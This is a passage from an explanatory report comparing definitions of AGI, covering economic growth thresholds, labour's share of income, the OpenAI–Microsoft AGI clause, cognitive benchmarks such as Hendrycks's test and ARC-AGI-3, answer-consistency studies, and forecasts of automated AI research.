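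A few sentences earlier, however, Nadella had given the target as "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%". These are different tests, and his benchmark cannot be applied without knowing which one he meant. World growth of 10% would be about three times the present rate, while 5% in rich countries would be two and a half times theirs. He also put growth in the developed world at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation.

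| Criterion | Threshold for annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Recent world growth, for comparison | About 3% | 23 years |
| Nadella | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Cotra | About 20–30% | 3.8 to 2.6 years |
| Davidson | More than 30% | Less than 2.6 years |

Prominent people in AI have predicted growth rates on both sides of these thresholds. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists predictions of 10–15% a year from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and annual doublings in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Growth at Amodei's rate would meet Nadella's threshold but not Cotra's.

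### What more workers do to output

The case for such numbers starts from a standard formula in economics, Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is labour. The exponent on L equals labour's share of national income, which economists often take to be two-thirds.

*Taking AGI Literally*, a draft by Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, puts AGI into this formula as extra labour. Its example assumes 100 million AI workers, about one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030, all in the United States and doubling in number every year. According to the draft, doubling the effective labour force raises output by a third each year, but if capital and technology stay the same, the formula gives 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59, a rise of 59%. If capital doubles too, output doubles.

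A third is more accurate for the early years, because 100 million AI workers do not double a labour force that already contains about 167 million people. With capital fixed, adding them would raise American output by 37%. The next three doublings of their number would raise it by 24%, 34% and 43%, and the increase per doubling would approach 59% only once people were a small minority of the workforce. These increases are still very large, but the thresholds apply to world output, which the first 100 million AIs would raise by only about 2% because the world already has roughly 3.6 billion workers.

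All of this assumes that an AI worker can replace a person in any task. Suppose instead that AI cannot do a tenth of the work, and that every product needs this tenth in fixed proportion, as every car needs a driver's seat. Out of 100 workers, 10 do this part today, and all 100 can do it once AI has taken over the rest. That is ten times as much of the scarce work, so output can rise at most tenfold, however many AIs the economy adds.

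Whether a tenfold rise passes a growth test depends on how long it takes. Over 30 years it is about 8% a year (10^(1/30) ≈ 1.08), which fails even Nadella's test, but over ten years it is about 26% a year, which passes Cotra's.

| Share of work AI cannot do | Limit on output | Annual growth if reached in 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | 58% | 26% | 17% |
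| 10% | 10 times | 26% | 12% | 8% |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 13% | 6% | 4% |

Real economies are more flexible than this, because customers can buy less of whatever is scarce and people can become more productive at the remaining work. But the original formula is probably too flexible. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, takes a middle position, in which tasks can partly stand in for one another. In its "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and American growth reaches 15% a year. In its "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. The paper gives no probability for either scenario.

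Cunningham replies to the bottleneck argument that AGI, by definition, can do every task a human can, including physical ones through a robot, so AGI has not arrived if some essential work still needs people. This is consistent, but it returns the dispute to which tasks AGI must be able to do. An AI that outperforms people at 90% of all work easily meets OpenAI's Charter definition, and it can be the same AI that produces 8% growth in the table.

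### Forecasts of 4% growth

Economists who study AI mostly expect it to fail every growth test for decades, even if it becomes extremely capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

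To separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy, the researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what the American economy would look like after each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and does years of research in months or days, while robots can help in any home or factory. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but respondents could assume that regulation or social norms would delay AI's use. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average.

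| Group | Median forecast of annual US growth, 2045–49 | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Growth of 4% is close to the US rate between 1951 and 1973. Under the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than under their overall forecast. They also predict that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for about 10 million lost jobs. In this scenario, AGI would have arrived in 2030 by most work-based definitions, but not by Nadella's, even in 2050.

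The economists' most common reason was that new technologies take a long time to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought unrest or many people leaving the workforce could slow growth.

Cunningham finds these forecasts hard to understand, because the rapid scenario comes close to full AGI and leaves another 20 years for further progress. Some respondents defended their moderate medians by saying that AGI could either raise or lower output. Cunningham answers that their forecast ranges should then have extended much lower, but the pessimistic end was generally higher in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecasts. The optimistic end did rise, and when Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' uncertainty about the late 2040s, they found a one-in-ten chance of growth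 above 8.4% in that scenario.

The study's sample is a weakness, because only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less often cited than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and location changed the results little, but it could not correct for whatever made people willing to spend eight hours on the subject. A more useful result for comparing definitions is that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would exist.

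### How fast organisations change

Cunningham's draft includes a calculation meant to show that slow adoption cannot hold growth down for long. It assumes that AI doubles the economy's potential output every year, and that actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap between the two each year, a rate at which half of a fixed gap would take 20 years to close. Growth would be 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 21% in the third, because the gap widens so fast that even a small fraction of it soon becomes large.

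This works only if firms and governments absorb a constant fraction of the gap, however wide it gets. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to doubt that. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Finding many more candidate drugs would not make any one trial finish sooner.

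Kapoor and colleagues do not treat such obstacles as permanent. They ask whether computer simulation could replace part of drug testing, and how regulators could reform. If they are right, the date AI passes a growth test depends partly on hospitals, courts and legislatures, and a country could delay AGI under this definition by refusing to change its rules.

They do call AI "transformative", which shows how much more loosely the word is now used. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), also applies it to electricity and the internet. Muehlhauser's chart puts the changes of the electrical age far below the level Open Philanthropy had in mind. Someone who expects AI to be as important as electricity can therefore agree that it will be transformative and still expect it to fail Karnofsky's test.

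Growth figures can also miss real changes. Korinek and colleagues note that GDP largely excludes what AI does for people in their own homes, so free tutoring or medical advice may hardly register. Faster growth may come too late to serve as a warning, since AI could put events beyond human control first.

### Labour's share of income

Workers now receive about 60% of American national income. Unlike a growth rate, that share directly reflects who or what is doing the work, and it should fall towards zero if machines did nearly everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out when this would happen.

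Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to turn computing power ("compute") into every kind of useful work. Some tasks may require a great deal of compute, so AGI makes it feasible to automate everything but not necessarily worthwhile. Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, such as producing energy and food, without which growth would stall, and "supplementary" tasks, such as crafts and hospitality, which growth does not need. As compute becomes abundant, machines take over all the bottleneck tasks, while people may keep some of the supplementary work.

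From then on, a worker is worth the compute needed to replace them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is Y = A × (Q + H). Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to reproduce everything the human workforce does, and A is output per unit of compute. Labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). H stays fixed while Q grows, so the share shrinks towards zero, even though each worker's wage stays at A times the compute needed to replace them.

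The decline could take a long time to show. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. At the lower brain estimate, the world's population has a combined capacity of roughly 10^26 operations per second, 100,000 times that of the computers. If someone discovered AGI tomorrow and compute then doubled every year, labour could, under the formula, keep more than half of all income for about 17 years and more than 1% for about 23. A criterion based on labour's share also needs a threshold above zero, because in the model the share approaches zero without reaching it.

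In the same model, growth may be a poor indicator of AGI. Output grows at the same rate as compute, so if compute grows at 5% a year under AGI, output does too. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster, by a factor that depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, but growth does not explode. Restrepo's AGI can do every job in the economy, but whether it passes Cotra's test depends on how fast people build data centres.

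Wages are an even less reliable sign. In Restrepo's model, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. That argument fails if AI and people compete for land, energy or other scarce resources, and even if it holds, individual workers could still earn less. In another model, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation within 20 years raises growth to 18% a year and cuts wages by about 85% (summarised in Cunningham, 2025, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*).

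| Case | Growth | Labour's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo, long run | Follows compute | Falls towards zero | Total at or above the old level |
| Korinek and Suh, automation in 20 years | About 18% a year | Falls steeply | Down about 85% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario for 2030 | 15% a year | 45% | 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in others than without AI |
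| A tenth of work always needs people | At most a tenfold rise in total | Rises | Rise with output |

The last row follows from the earlier bottleneck example. If AI does nine-tenths of the work for almost nothing, nearly all income goes to the people who do the remaining tenth, because theirs is the only work in short supply. AI could then multiply output tenfold in a decade, which would pass Cotra's test, while labour's share of income rose instead of falling.

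Advanced AI could instead shrink the economy. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers an economy in which AI has taken most of the work and wages have collapsed. Firms may stop investing if nobody can afford the extra output. Labour's share of income would then suggest that AGI had arrived, even though the economy was in recession.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

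For several years, a lot of money depended on a definition of AGI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract uses the Charter's definition with one small change, from "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". A collection of specialised programs might therefore meet the Charter's definition but not the contract's.

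Under these terms OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration. It could have withheld its most valuable technology from Microsoft and offered it to other customers, and the right to declare AGI gave it power in negotiations even if it never used it. Microsoft benefited from delay because it could keep building products with OpenAI's models. When Nadella mocked self-declared AGI milestones in 2025, Microsoft stood to lose from such a declaration.

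A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced judgement with a profit threshold as the test for AGI. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Most of that was probably owed to Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 with a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested. The threshold suited Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights without a system that could generate enough profit to pay it in full.

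California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reports that the target was also to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. Four such increases would raise $92 billion to $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI threshold followed the investors' entitlements, as the reported wording implies, AGI became harder to achieve each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

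Profit is a poor proxy for ability because it depends on competition as much as on the product. Suppose an AI does work worth $1 trillion a year. A company with no rivals might keep 30% of that as profit and reach the $100 billion threshold in four months. If three rivals had equally good systems and competition pushed margins down to 1%, the same company would need ten years, and if it gave the model away, it would never reach the threshold. Apple and Microsoft have each earned about $100 billion in a single year from products that nobody considers AGI. The phrase "able to generate" is also a problem because the parties could have argued about what a system might earn long before it had earned anything.

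In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* adds that Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models that achieve AGI. Microsoft would now have lost much less from an early declaration, and as a major shareholder it would have shared in OpenAI's gains. In February 2026 both companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

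Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the idea. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026), published on 27 April, makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive but still lets it run through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

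Both companies gained from the change. Siegler argues in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence* that OpenAI mainly wanted to sell its models through Amazon's cloud, where Anthropic was winning customers. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue and no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would end its access to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's licence ends in 2032 whether or not anyone has built AGI.

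## Matching human cognitive abilities

Tests of cognitive ability examine an AI system directly, much as psychologists examine people. They do not measure company profits or economic growth, which can change for many reasons besides AI, so a system could pass them before it had replaced any workers. The designers of such a test must decide which abilities make up intelligence, how to combine the results, and which people to compare the AI with.

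### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, is the most detailed of these tests. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many kinds of mental test and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory organises these groups into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones, and almost all the major intelligence tests now draw on it.

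Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total. They then divided the points among narrower skills, so that calculus, for example, is worth 2%. They define an AI that scores 100% as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
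| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
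| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 for the other seven abilities. The total therefore depends heavily on the weights. If those three abilities made up half of the score instead of 30%, GPT-5 would have 68%. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. Taken literally, this would mean that a model's overall score is the lowest of its ten scores, which is 0% for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scoring them this way would not show the large improvement between the two models, although the total also does not show that long-term memory failed to improve.

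A future system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, so it would forget every conversation by the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing all ten scores. The total can mislead people about how close AGI is, but it cannot lead to a false announcement of AGI, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

A score of 100% is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions ask about contrapposto, a pose in Greek sculpture, and the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and many university graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a degree requires. They also let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the questions in advance,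 but two graders may give the same system different scores.

The zero for memory is controversial. A model can partly make up for a lack of memory by rereading long records of earlier work or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength to cover a weakness, and argue that rereading takes too much computation and becomes unreliable when a task lasts weeks. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, replies that a model will obviously score zero for memory if the testers switch off the tools it uses to remember. The post also asks why the testers let GPT-5 write out its reasoning step by step, since that also uses a strength, in writing, to cover a weakness, in logic.

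The post points out a real inconsistency. A fairer test would let the system use whatever it normally has access to and check what it remembers a month later. If rereading old records is as poor a substitute for memory as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, the system will still fail.

The 57% score is also out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several generations of models had come out since. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Without official scores for 2026 models, nobody can say how much of the remaining 43 points AI has gained.

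### From levels to profiles

Google DeepMind's approach uses a series of levels rather than a single threshold. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues arranged AI systems in a grid by performance and generality. The performance levels are "emerging" (roughly that of an unskilled person), "competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th percentile), "virtuoso" (the 99th percentile) and "superhuman" (better than any human). Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces the grid, lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow virtuosos.

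Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the grid placed the language models of around 2024 only at the "emerging" level, though the full name of that level is "Emerging AGI". Someone who says AGI arrived with the first chatbots and someone who says it is still far away can therefore both cite the grid, unless they say which level they mean.

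The percentiles are imprecise because they depend on who counts as a "skilled adult". A translation program might be better than 90% of people who speak both languages but worse than most professional translators. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions, credits the grid with treating generality explicitly and grading autonomy separately. But it finds that the percentiles need to be specified further, and that no procedure governs changes to the levels or the tests behind them. DeepMind could therefore revise the scale as it chooses while competing to reach the top level.

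DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents a more detailed plan and lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

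Under the plan, testers first give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty, kept private so that no model can have trained on them. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the AI outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total, so a high score for reasoning cannot offset a low one for memory.

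Burnell and colleagues object that earlier tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they would test the whole system, including any tools built into it. They admit the odd consequence that better software makes the same model more "intelligent", as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

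*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) describes three possible profiles for an AI system: below the human median on at least one of ten cognitive faculties, above the median on all ten, and at the 99th percentile on all ten. It does not specify which of these would count as AGI, and even a system with the third profile would need further scrutiny because no sample captures the full range of human ability. No system had a complete profile when the paper was written, because there were no good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Google announced a public competition to create them.

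### How quickly AI learns something new

Most cognitive tests measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently someone acquires new skills. By this definition, a person who learns to play good chess in a month has shown more intelligence than one who takes ten years to play equally well. A program that has practised on millions of games may beat both and still be a slow learner.

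Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests around this idea. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its tests use only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as the fact that objects persist and can block each other. They avoid language, numbers and cultural symbols, so knowing more facts should not help.

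In the original test, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, most AI approaches scored below 20% until 2024. Models that reason at length before answering then made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes per puzzle.

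The foundation believes that AI companies have since weakened both tests, deliberately or not, by training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the tests' colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. A model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles doesn't have to learn anything new to solve the next one, so its score no longer measures what Chollet intended.

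ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score for each level is (h ÷ a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used, with a cap for AIs that beat the baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

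This formula can give a less capable system a higher score. An AI that completes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and cannot solve the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. That ranking makes sense if intelligence is efficiency, but not if AGI means being able to do what people can do. The formula also counts only moves in the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, thinking between moves does not lower the score, so a system could use a data centre for hours to choose one action and still count as efficient.

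"Human level" also has an unusual meaning here. The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, but it counts a game as solvable if at least two of ten members of the public finish it. Up to eight of the ten may have failed a given game, although six or more solved many of them. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among only the people who completed it, so a typical adult could score well below 100%.

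The best models scored 0.5% or less when the test came out in March 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra. The foundation gives models no special software for the test, because such software can contain a human's solution. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a program researchers had built around it. In another, it scored 0% either way.

The foundation takes the 97.1% as evidence that models can read the game's images well enough, since they succeeded once they had the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that the results depend on perception, not planning. If so, a low score may partly mean that the model had trouble recognising shapes in a grid of numbers, where a person sees a picture.

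The foundation uses the tests to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and expects to need new versions as AI improves. It does not treat a score of 100% on any version as AGI. On this approach, AGI arrives when nobody can design another test that people learn quickly and AI does not. This definition is hard for a company to game, but it also means nobody can set a qualifying score in advance.

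### Which people to compare AI with

These tests compare AI with well-educated adults, skilled adults, secondary-school graduates or successful players of a game. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that opposes building AGI, shows how much the choice of comparison group matters by defining three kinds of AGI. "Weak" AGI performs at the level of an average human. "Partial" AGI does most tasks as well as an expert, but with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI autonomously does roughly all human intellectual tasks at least as well as experts.

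A LessWrong post called *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* defends the lower standards. It argues that defining AGI as AI that can do anything a human can do on a computer requires genius in every field at once, because some humans are Einstein. No person meets that standard, which is also Chen and colleagues' objection to requiring universal mastery. The post uses "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that has average reasoning but might lack long-term memory or good perception. Even a system with below-average ability to solve new problems would be "baby AGI", which the post said already existed. AI that matches the best humans at everything can be called "superintelligence". The post also warns that a very demanding definition lets people keep saying "it's not AGI" until it is too late.

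One reader replied that a definition that includes most humans is the bad one, because humanity's most interesting achievements come from people who can do things most people can't. The reader added that people who have heard for years that AGI might kill everyone will assume the word refers to something that powerful, which an AI with average abilities is not. The post's author answered that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence.

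Each of them is right about a different use of the word. A test that everyone fails is useless for deciding whether a machine has the kind of intelligence that people have. Average ability is a poor guide to when AI could transform physics or endanger humanity, because the average adult can do neither. But a machine might need only a few exceptional skills to do these things, not genius at everything.

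A definition that required AI to be above the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties would be meant to describe an ordinary person, but most people would not meet it. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would qualify (½ to the tenth power). The share would be higher in practice because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one person in eleven would qualify.

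Another reader proposed, as a compromise, that AGI should do every computer task as well as the median person with a month of training. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for example, but we would expect AGI to play like someone who has practised a little. The post's author liked the idea, provided that the AI received the same training as the person. This would make the ability to learn part of the definition, as Chollet wanted. But after a month of training, the median person still can't read X-rays or argue a case in court. If the definition allowed as much training as each task needs, AGI would have to match professionals.

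Measurement cannot settle which people AI should be compared with. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2024) argues that definitions of AGI present such choices as technical when they are value judgements, including about who is included or excluded, and that more people should take part in making them. For example, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, but its sample questions are in English and ask who is president of the United States, so it assumes a particular kind of education.

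### General at which tasks?

Angshul Majumdar, in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that changing the human standard cannot solve the problem, because "general" has no meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them, and what resources, such as time and computing power, the system may use. Generality is then the system's average score over that mix of tasks.

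Suppose an AI scores 100% on writing letters and analysing data but only 50% on handling phone calls, and the pass mark is 90%. If its scores are weighted by each task's share of the work, it averages 95% and passes in an office where calls make up 10% of the work. In an office where calls make up 30%, it averages 85% and fails. Whether the same AI counts as "general" therefore depends partly on the office's mix of work.

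Majumdar argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a system its status as AGI. This is true only of a system right at the threshold. If scores run from 0 to 100, changing 1% of the mix can move the average by at most one point, so an AI with an average of 95 would still have at least 94, above a pass mark of 90. The argument is stronger if a "small change" means rewording every task slightly, because an AI could then, in principle, go from solving every task to solving none. Experiments would be needed to show whether real systems are that fragile.

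Majumdar also uses results from mathematical logic to show that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether it is AGI. An AI cannot reliably certify itself either. Testers don't need a method that works for every possible program to assess a particular AI. If they draw 1,000 tasks at random from a specified mix and the AI solves 990, its true success rate on that mix is very probably between 98% and 99.5%. Universities assess students similarly, by sampling questions from a syllabus.

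Majumdar argues that humans are not general in any absolute sense, because they are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI. However, a driving test is also relative to one country's roads and rules, and it is still useful because everyone knows what it covers. Majumdar's argument gives a good reason to publish the tasks and their weights with any claim that AGI has arrived, but it does not show that every such list is arbitrary.

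### Getting easy questions right every time

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much slight rewording affects models' answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they asked 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem that use different names, wording or images.

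The researchers asked each model every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, how often it would answer the same question correctly four times out of four, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four versions four times. These are the figures for the five models that did best on the last measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times out of four | Right 16 times out of 16 across a family |
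|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

If mistakes happened at random, a model with 96.9% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because these models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question four times hardly lowers its score, while adding the other three versions lowers it by about five points. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three. Small changes to a task can therefore make a model fail, as Majumdar's argument suggests. But the best models solved most families every time, so rewording a question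 usually doesn't make them fail.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Longer reasoning mostly helped with text and symbols. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision.

The models score higher than people on a single try. Kelly and colleagues gave the original version of each question to four people, who could use only pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The selection should have favoured people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people solved and that at least one earlier model got wrong at least once. Because of this selection, the results don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks.

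Nobody tested whether people answer consistently. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and made mistakes at random, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. If they always gave the same answer to the same question, so that only the four versions mattered, they would get all 16 right 68% of the time. Both figures are lower than every model's score in the table. These calculations are rough, but they show why 85.8% is not evidence that the models are less reliable than people.

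A pass mark for AGI means little without a rule for scoring repeated attempts. With a pass mark of 95%, all five models would pass on a single try, but none would pass if a question counted only when all 16 answers to it were right. With a pass mark of 85%, three would pass under that stricter rule. If one correct answer out of 16 were enough, all five would score 100%.

The right rule depends on what the AI is for. A mathematician who can check each proof needs an AI to succeed only once in many attempts. But an AI with 97.8% accuracy that read 1,000 labels a day in a hospital without supervision would misread about 22 of them daily. Whichever rule a definition of AGI uses, the AI and the people it is compared with have to take the test under that rule, or the results won't show whether the AI has reached human level.

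## Automating AI research

Some forecasters try to predict when AI will be able to do AI research, regardless of its other abilities. Such a system could help design a successor that does the research even better. It might also help fix any weaknesses it had, such as a lack of long-term memory or a tendency to misread pictures. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is accelerating AI research.

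The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario as going from AI that does all of a company's coding to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, AI would meet most definitions of AGI within a span of months, and the choice between them would matter much less.

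### How the feedback loop works

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three steps. More capable AI does more and better research. This increases the total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. The greater effort then produces more capable AI.

Whether each round is faster than the last depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each round doubles the speed of research. If each improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second round takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7. If each needs three times as much work, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does the research.

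Davidson therefore treats full automation of AI research and an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence, as separate predictions. Recent evidence has made him much more confident that full automation will happen soon, but only moderately more confident of an explosion. AI has already sped up research without being held back by a shortage of computing power, which counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

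### From coder to top expert

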